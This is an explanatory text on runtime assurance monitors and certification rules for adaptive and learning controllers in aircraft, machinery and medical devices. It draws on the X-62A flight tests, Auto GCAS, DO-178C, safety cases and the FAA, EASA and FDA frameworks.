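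The delay matters too, because the faulty controller is still in charge until it ends. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, stopping on dry ground takes 12.9 metres instead of 12. The designer has to allow for the worst command the motors can carry out, but does not need to know why the controller might give it.

The designer could assume braking of 3 m/s² all the time, but the vehicle would then stop 6.7 metres earlier than necessary on dry ground. Estimating the braking during the drive would give a tighter threshold. ASTM allows thresholds that change in operation, though it warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin. But a threshold that depends on a learned estimate puts an adaptive component back into the monitor, which was supposed to be simple.

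### Machine-learned pilots in an F-16

The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses the X-62A, also called VISTA, to test experimental flight controls. The Air Current describes the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Engineers gave the aircraft new computers for machine learning in 2022 but did not change the trips.

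In early December 2022, developers in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, loaded their software into the X-62A and flew it over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, which had its own programme, counts 12 flight tests across both programmes between 1 and 16 December. The DARPA project had made 21 test flights by September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres and ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose passes, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

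Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines a flight. Engineers retrained the controller daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The controller seems to have adapted only during this ground training, but the pilots still flew with a new controller each time. Nobody could have redone a full FMEA every night. The safety trips needed no new analysis because they depend on the aircraft's limits, not on the software under test. This is probably the best argument the flights provide for runtime assurance.

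There appears to be no public record of how often the monitor tripped. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". However, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the safety pilots had an on/off switch and never had to take over from the algorithms. Since a trip hands control to the pilot, either no trip occurred on the flights AVweb means, or AVweb counts only the takeovers that pilots chose to make. If there were no trips, the learned controllers never tested the monitor, whereas many trips would mean that the controllers often flew the aircraft close to its limits.

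The pilots did catch one problem. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that the software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. A monitor of the aircraft's own limits could easily have missed this problem, because an aircraft can close too fast on another without exceeding any of them. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, as seems likely, the two aircraft would close 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, too little time for a safety pilot to do much about a mistake.

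Edwards says the flights proved that aerospace can use non-deterministic artificial intelligence safely. The flights are weak statistical evidence for this. Even if the controller had stayed the same, 21 flights without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 13% per flight. Gray claims more cautiously that each test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16. His claim covers the whole arrangement, including the trips and the two people on board. The setting was also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

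### Guardrails that blend instead of switching

A safety trip takes the aircraft away from the experimental controller, which interrupts the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that takes over gradually. It belongs to the family of barrier functions that some learning safety filters use. Many times during a flight, it simulates what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin left in the simulated turn is *h*. The command that reaches the aircraft is

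*u* = (1 − λ) · *u*_pilot + λ · *u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

where β sets how sharply the monitor takes over, and λ stays at 1 if *h* falls to zero or below. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. If λ is 0.5 while the pilot asks for 4 g and the backup for 1 g, the aircraft gets a command for 2.5 g. The ASTM design has no such mixture, because its switch passes on only one source at a time.

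The team flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it stayed out of restricted airspace while the pilot kept rolling towards it.

Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but their data show some smaller problems. The load on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response is more complicated. This is the stopping-distance error on a small scale, and it did no harm here. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger takeover by the backup would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

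The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The monitor limited load, altitude and position, but not speed, and the model left out the equation for airspeed because the monitor did not control it. Singletary and colleagues now suggest limits on pitch and on the angle of the wing to the airflow. Designers still have to list the dangerous states a monitor should prevent, even if the monitor doesn't account for their causes.

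*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already used a related monitor in simulation to supervise a neural network on a model of the X-62A. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that flights of its missile-evasion software had covered more than 100 test points, and its engineers corrected the code and had it back in the aircraft within hours. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes another project, which tested extra rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.

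### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no machine learning. The Air Force began installing it on its F-16s in autumn 2014. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

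In ASTM's worked example of ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the unverified complex function. A licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. In January and July 2020, two F-16 pilots over Nevada passed out under high g-forces, and Auto GCAS recovered both aircraft, according to Popular Science. Other pilots lose track of the ground because they are concentrating on a target. The system needs no information about which of these has happened.

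| Source | Saved, or expected to be |
|---|---|
| Forecast before fielding | 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life |
| AFRL | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s and 13 pilots |
| The EurAsian Times | 12 F-16s and three F-22s |

The forecast comes from DefenceTalk, and the later counts come from AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. The counts probably differ because they date from different times. The system has already saved more people than its promoters expected it to save over the F-16's whole remaining life. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the system and have an interest in its reputation, but when a pilot was unconscious in a dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without it.

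AFRL also says that flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Few hazards suit a monitor so well, because the ground does not move, one manoeuvre avoids it in nearly every case, and an aircraft that is climbing away is safe for the moment. Avoiding a collision in a dogfight is harder to automate this way because the obstacle is another aircraft, which may turn in the same direction.

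### The cost of needless takeovers

A monitor that takes over too readily is also a problem. A pilot flying low through a valley does not want the aircraft to pull up at every ridge. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS therefore acts only after a human pilot would have. This reduces needless takeovers but leaves little room for error in the terrain map or in the model of how fast the aircraft can pull up. The X-62A's Guardrails erred on the side of acting early, starting well above the altitude floor.

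Even a very reliable monitor can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it checks the aircraft ten times a second, and each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly triggering a takeover. That comes to one needless takeover about every 28 hours. If the controller needs to be stopped once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 needless takeovers for each useful one. A needless takeover can be dangerous. The X-15's gyroscope monitor, for example, disconnected a working gyroscope in the middle of a spin.

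ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chattering, in which control flips rapidly between the two controllers. A common remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it over. For example, the delivery vehicle's monitor might switch to the brakes when the wall is 12 metres away but not give control back until it is 20 metres away.

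### What the monitor's designers still have to list

A safety monitor removes the need to list failures inside the controller it guards, but not failures in the rest of the system. ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the backup.

| What can fail | Example |
|---|---|
| Input data | Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, and either may be wrong |
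| Model of the plant | The vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5 |
| List of limits | The X-62A lost speed while the monitor guarded its altitude |
| Switching | Control flips between pilot and backup, and the aircraft bobs |
| Backup controller | It cannot fly the damaged aircraft |
| Safe state | Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath |

The monitor's failure modes are much easier to list than the learning controller's. Its parts have fixed functions and do not learn, so FMEA works on them as it does on any other equipment. The limits are also easier to state. Nobody could say what gain was too high for the aircraft in the FMEA worksheet, but a test director can say that the aircraft must not go below 18,700 feet.

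The rows for the backup and the safe state are harder to deal with. Designers want adaptive controllers for aircraft that have changed, for instance through damage, but they verify the backup on an aircraft they know. When NASA's F-15 was at its least stable in the margin tests, it was much closer to losing control under the conventional controller, which served as the backup, than with the network on. With slightly worse damage, switching the network off might have caused the loss of control that the monitor was there to prevent. Coverage can therefore shrink in the conditions for which the designers added the learning.

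A safe state may not exist. A delivery vehicle can usually stop, though a stationary car may block an ambulance, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that learns in flight, with a backup controller to take over if it fails and a pilot to take over if the backup fails. An uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to take over, so in one German cargo design the monitor ends the flight over unpopulated land.

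### Warnings before the limit

The monitors described so far check the vehicle's state or its commands. Both may look normal while a control loop slowly loses stability, until it starts to oscillate. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect this loss earlier, without a model of the plant. The method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near instability to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists use the same effect to look for tipping points.

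The simplest case is a deviation *x* that shrinks by a constant factor *a* at each step while noise keeps disturbing it:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *a* · *x*ₙ + noise

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is then equal to *a*. When *a* is 0.7, a disturbance halves in about two steps, and at 0.95 it takes more than 13. As *a* approaches 1, the system stops recovering. The team took the actuator's output or the rotor speeds, removed the slow changes that are part of normal control, and calculated the autocorrelation over a short moving window.

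They first simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and strengthened the force that topples the pole. Each row covers 100 runs.

| Toppling force, relative to normal | Average error in angle (thousandths of a radian) | Median autocorrelation | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 10.3 | 0.83 | 0 |
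| 3 | 544 | Not calculated | 98 |

At twice the normal force, the error was no larger than at half the normal force, but the autocorrelation had already risen from its normal 0.74 to 0.79. Someone would still have to decide whether that rise should trigger an alarm.

The team then cut pieces off one propeller of a small quadrotor. With a 21.5% loss of thrust on that rotor, the autocorrelation was clearly higher even in a gentle hover. When the quadrotor tried to fly figures of eight, three of five flights ended in a crash and the other two in uncontrolled climbs. A loss of about 14.5% showed up in the autocorrelation only when the quadrotor flew figures of eight, which it could still follow.

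An indicator like this could help with the detection score for an adaptive gain, which nobody could fill in. In Rohrs's example with a constant sensor offset, the gain drifts for many minutes before the loop goes unstable, which would leave time to act on a warning. Van Beers and colleagues did not test an adaptive controller, though they suggest using the indicators to make learning safer. They recommend using the indicators alongside existing monitors, because a sudden fault, such as a propeller breaking off in one piece, gives the system no time to slow down first.

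## How certification rules treat controllers that change after approval

A runtime monitor can limit the harm from a learning controller's bad commands, but a regulator still has to approve the whole aircraft before it carries passengers. That approval applies to the version the regulator examined, and aviation rules almost never allow a controller to alter its own gains afterwards. The rules for factory machines and medical devices allow more change, provided the maker sets the limits in advance.

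### What DO-178C asks for

Makers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the aviation association RTCA. Applicants may propose another method, but Jacklin noted that nobody had defined an alternative to the previous edition, DO-178B, so engineers treated its guidance as requirements. The standard has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

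Suppose a fixed pitch controller must move the tail 4 degrees within 0.05 seconds to counter a nose rise of 10 degrees a second. The developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which code serves which requirement. A tester then simulates a nose rise of 10 degrees a second and checks that the tail moves 4 degrees. A reviewer can use the records to find any requirement that has no code, or any code that serves no requirement. Engineers also test the software with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

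If the controller has an adaptive gain, the same input of 10 degrees a second may produce 4 degrees of tail movement today and 6 next week. Both may be right, so the tester has no expected result to check against. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds that even a gain confined to a narrow range can take infinitely many values, so no set of tests covers them all. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) traces the difficulty to civil certification's underlying idea that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

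A learning controller could nevertheless pass much of the process. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) separates the program that runs a neural network from the rules the network has learned. The program is ordinary deterministic code, and its developers could meet the standard at level A. This would show that the network computes its outputs correctly from its weights, but not how those outputs will affect the aircraft. The weight that caused the F-15's roll oscillation was a number in memory that no requirement mentioned.

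### Six harder tasks out of 25

In his 2008 analysis, Jacklin reviewed 25 tasks in DO-178B and marked six as harder for adaptive systems: setting performance requirements, setting software requirements, planning the verification, writing the test cases, preparing the certification plan and recording development. The last two are harder partly because engineers tune adaptive controllers by trial and error and seldom record what did not work, while under the standard they should define the tests before they write any code.

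He rated listing software failure modes as only more complex, which is fair for the code but not for a learned gain. Adaptation also makes redundancy harder. For critical functions, the preferred design under DO-178B is two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two adaptive controllers can reach the same end state by different routes, and comparing them along the way would indicate a fault when both are working.

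Some developers argued that adaptive software could meet every guideline with existing methods. Jacklin agreed that they could produce all the documents the guidelines call for, but DO-178B has no measure of whether the documents are good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers decide that case by case, and for adaptive control they had no earlier approval to compare with.

He saw two ways forward: monitoring the controller in flight, or giving it a narrower job so that the tests can be more specific. His example is a wings-level button on a light aircraft's autopilot, which can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll. Its makers certified it as part of a pilot's tool rather than as an automatic adaptive controller.

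### Constraining the design first

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software checks alone cannot make an adaptive system safe. They proposed that applicants build a structured safety argument, derive design requirements from it, and only then apply DO-178C. This newer standard helps because its supplements let developers replace some testing with mathematical analysis.

The analysis covers one hypothetical flight controller, which learns continuously but uses what it has learned only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. It excludes programs that rewrite their own code, which were judged too difficult to model. The table lists the analysis's five safety objectives alongside problems that other controllers and monitors have had.

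| Objective | Proposed means | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is stable and converges | Proofs and computer models during development | Rohrs's small lag broke the assumptions of such proofs |
| It stays stable in operation | Limits on learned values, with a monitor and a fallback | The fallback may be unable to fly a damaged aircraft |
| It acts only when appropriate | Trigger from aircraft health monitoring | The X-15's detector took a spin for a broken gyroscope |
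| Switching is smooth | Gradual fade between controllers | The X-62A bobbed as control passed back and forth |
| It does not learn from noise | Dead band on the inputs | The F-15's dead zones left a bad weight uncorrected |

The proposal by Wilkinson and colleagues is the most concrete of its period, but they ran out of resources before checking every DO-178C objective, and they warned that some of the necessary tools did not exist. They wanted to divide the learned values into a small number of classes so that one test could cover a whole class, but reported that nobody knew how. The study is research and does not set FAA policy.

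### Safety cases

An applicant seeking approval through a safety case states claims about the system, supplies evidence, and writes out the argument connecting them. Independent assessors then judge the whole case. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) recommends this as an alternative to DO-178B, which he describes as concerned with correctness rather than safety. Standards like DO-178B prescribe the evidence an applicant must produce but leave the argument implicit.

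The lorry's adaptive cruise control allows a small example:

- *Claim:* the controller never makes a speed error larger.
- *Argument:* the error shrinks for any *r* between 0 and 2, and the software limits the gain so that *r* stays above 0 and cannot exceed 1.8, even in an empty lorry.
- *Evidence:* measurements of how an empty lorry responds to the throttle, and tests of the limit.
- *Assumption:* no lorry in service responds more strongly than the one the engineers measured.

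The claim holds for every gain the controller can learn, so nobody has to predict which one it will learn. When a controller adapts continuously, Rushby looks for proofs of this kind, so that learning affects performance but not safety. The proof does depend on an assumption about the throttle response. If a workshop fits an engine that responds 20% more strongly, *r* can reach 2.16 and the errors grow. Rushby suggests monitoring the assumptions during operation, which here means measuring the throttle response.

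He would accept a lower hurdle for adaptation that starts only when the aircraft is otherwise doomed, but the trigger then becomes critical. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from an upset when a protection mechanism reset their flight displays. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, and the designers had considered such a reading implausible. Rushby's bound on the risk from wrong triggering is

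(1 − *f*) · *c* · *P*

where *f* is the share of flights that need adaptation, *c* is the cost of adapting when it is not needed, and *P* is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger it wrongly. Suppose one flight in 10 million needs adaptation, and a wrong trigger is as costly as a missing one. Adaptation can then save at most one aircraft in 10 million flights, so *P* has to be below about one in 10 million for the bound to show a benefit. The bound treats a flawed monitor as if it triggered wrongly on every flight, so the true requirement is looser. It is still far beyond the confidence that engineers usually have in an argument.

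Rushby thinks the most likely flaw is in the safety case, in which case the monitor would work correctly but check the wrong thing. A colleague had found errors in several published safety cases. Automated reasoning tools can help find such errors. In an exercise based on the fuel computers of an Airbus A340, the tool could not verify the argument until it included three assumptions, including that two faulty computers never give the same output. An analyst could list the violation of each assumption in an FMEA as a possible failure.

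Alexander and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one. Engineers would run both controllers side by side and show that they behave alike in every condition the conventional one can handle. For the remaining conditions, they would simulate kinds of damage that only the adaptive controller survives. This comparison doesn't require an absolute failure rate. However, the engineers have to choose which damage to simulate, so the argument doesn't cover damage that nobody thought of.

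### Where aviation stands now

The FAA first released its AI safety roadmap in August 2024. Its guiding principles, listed in FAA slides (2024), include distinguishing learned AI, which stays the same in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, not a rule that applicants can follow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report the US government published in June, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

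The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning uses examples without them. Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is still to come (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A concept paper from June 2026 adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A developer can use any of these learning methods and still freeze the model before service.

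The industry standard now in preparation excludes controllers that learn in service. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, and to level C or below. A controller whose failure could destroy an aircraft belongs at level A, so it would fall outside the standard even if its developers froze it. A frozen controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the simulated delivery drone's, would also fall outside it.

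The committee presents the exclusion as a way to limit risk while the technology is new. Even with this exclusion, work on the standard has been slow. The first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

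No regulator appears to have approved a civil airliner flight controller that learns in service. The last direct statement is from 2018, when Nguyen, who led NASA's research group on such controllers, wrote in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that none had been certified for commercial airspace. An approval since then would have been a notable first. The draft standard provides no way to obtain one, though an applicant could still try to negotiate a special case with the regulator.

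### Self-evolving machines in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as factory robots and driverless warehouse vehicles, and allows "self-evolving behaviour".

The maker's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as the machine evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

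The warehouse vehicle learned to take a blind corner at full speed because it had met few workers there. Under these rules, its maker could let it learn routes and timetables but would have to cap its speed at the corner, regardless of its experience. The maker needs to know that blind corners are dangerous, but doesn't need to predict what each vehicle will learn. If nobody thinks of the corner, the rule against hazardous changes still applies in law, but the vehicle's software won't enforce it there.

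The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning parts that perform safety functions and evolve. A maker can avoid this assessment by keeping the safety function conventional, for example with a fixed laser scanner that stops the vehicle when someone is near. This gives makers a reason to separate the learning from the protection, as designers do in runtime assurance.

### An insulin pump with a list of permitted changes

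Since December 2022, US law has let medical device makers ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks.

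In this invented plan, an insulin pump uses a frozen neural network to predict the wearer's blood glucose half an hour ahead and sets the dose from that prediction. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose.

1. *Permitted change:* once a year, the maker may retrain the network on new data. The inputs, the maximum dose and the rule that stops insulin when glucose is low all stay the same.
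2. *Protocol:* the maker tests the new network on records from 2,000 wearers that it did not use in training. The average prediction error must not rise in any age group. The maker then releases the network to 1,000 wearers for 30 days and withdraws it if it causes a severe low.
3. *Risk assessment:* the main danger is a prediction that is too high, which leads to an overdose. The maximum dose and the stopping rule limit the harm, which is why the plan does not let the maker touch them.

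A year later, the engineers have four proposals:

| Proposal | Under the plan | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Network A: error falls in every age group | Passes the first test | Trial release to 1,000 wearers |
| Network B: error falls on average but rises from 20 to 23 mg/dL in young children | Fails | Keep the old network |
| Raise the maximum dose | Not a permitted change | New application |
| Let each pump retrain itself overnight | Not a permitted change | New application |

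The trial release gives 30,000 days of use. If no severe low occurs in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000 days, by the 3/*N* bound. At that rate, 100,000 wearers would have ten severe lows a day, so the maker would have to keep monitoring after the full release.

The plan makes the analyst's work manageable because it replaces an open-ended set of future controllers with one type of change and a test for it. The team can revisit the affected rows of its FMEA before each release. The fourth proposal is harder because a pump that retrains overnight would have to run the protocol without an engineer, using one wearer's records instead of records from 2,000 wearers. The FDA's guidance does allow automatic changes and changes that differ between devices.

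When a device adapts by a fixed rule, the regulator can assess that rule as part of the product. In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin-dosing system that starts from the wearer's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person. Approving an adaptive controller is easier for insulin dosing than for an airliner, partly because the system starts the same way for each new wearer, so a clinical trial can observe the whole learning process in many people. Blood glucose also changes over minutes rather than fractions of a second, and a wearer who notices a problem can disconnect the pump and inject insulin by hand.

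### The case for freezing, and its cost

Freezing a controller before it enters service ensures that the system in use is the one that was tested. Every failure-free hour in the fleet then counts as evidence about the same controller, and engineers who find a fault can correct it in every vehicle. Freezing also prevents harmful learning in service. Nguyen writes that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all".

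A frozen controller can tolerate changes in the plant that stay within its gain margin, such as a slightly worn throttle, but it cannot compensate for larger ones. Designers can store extra gains only for damage they have anticipated. NASA's destabilised F-15 was much closer to losing control with learning off than with it on.

Retraining on the ground can correct for slow drift if someone notices it, but it comes too late when a wing loses a panel in flight. Developers of a frozen controller also have to look for hazardous situations before each release, as car makers do under ISO 21448, because the controller cannot adjust to any they miss.

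For airliners, the argument for freezing is still stronger. Suppose damage that a fixed controller can't handle occurs on one flight in 10 million, and learning would save half of those aircraft. Learning then saves one aircraft per 20 million flights, so it must cause fewer losses than that on the other flights. By the 3/*N* bound, showing this from experience would take 60 million flights without a loss caused by learning, which is more than a year of flights by all the world's airlines. A proof that covers every value the controller can learn could replace most of that experience, but only while its assumptions hold on the damaged aircraft.

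Adaptive control is easier to accept when a failure endangers fewer people. Jacklin thought that military users in restricted airspace might tolerate some failures that civil aviation could not. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing already uses adaptive control in production for the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb that carries no crew and flies only once.
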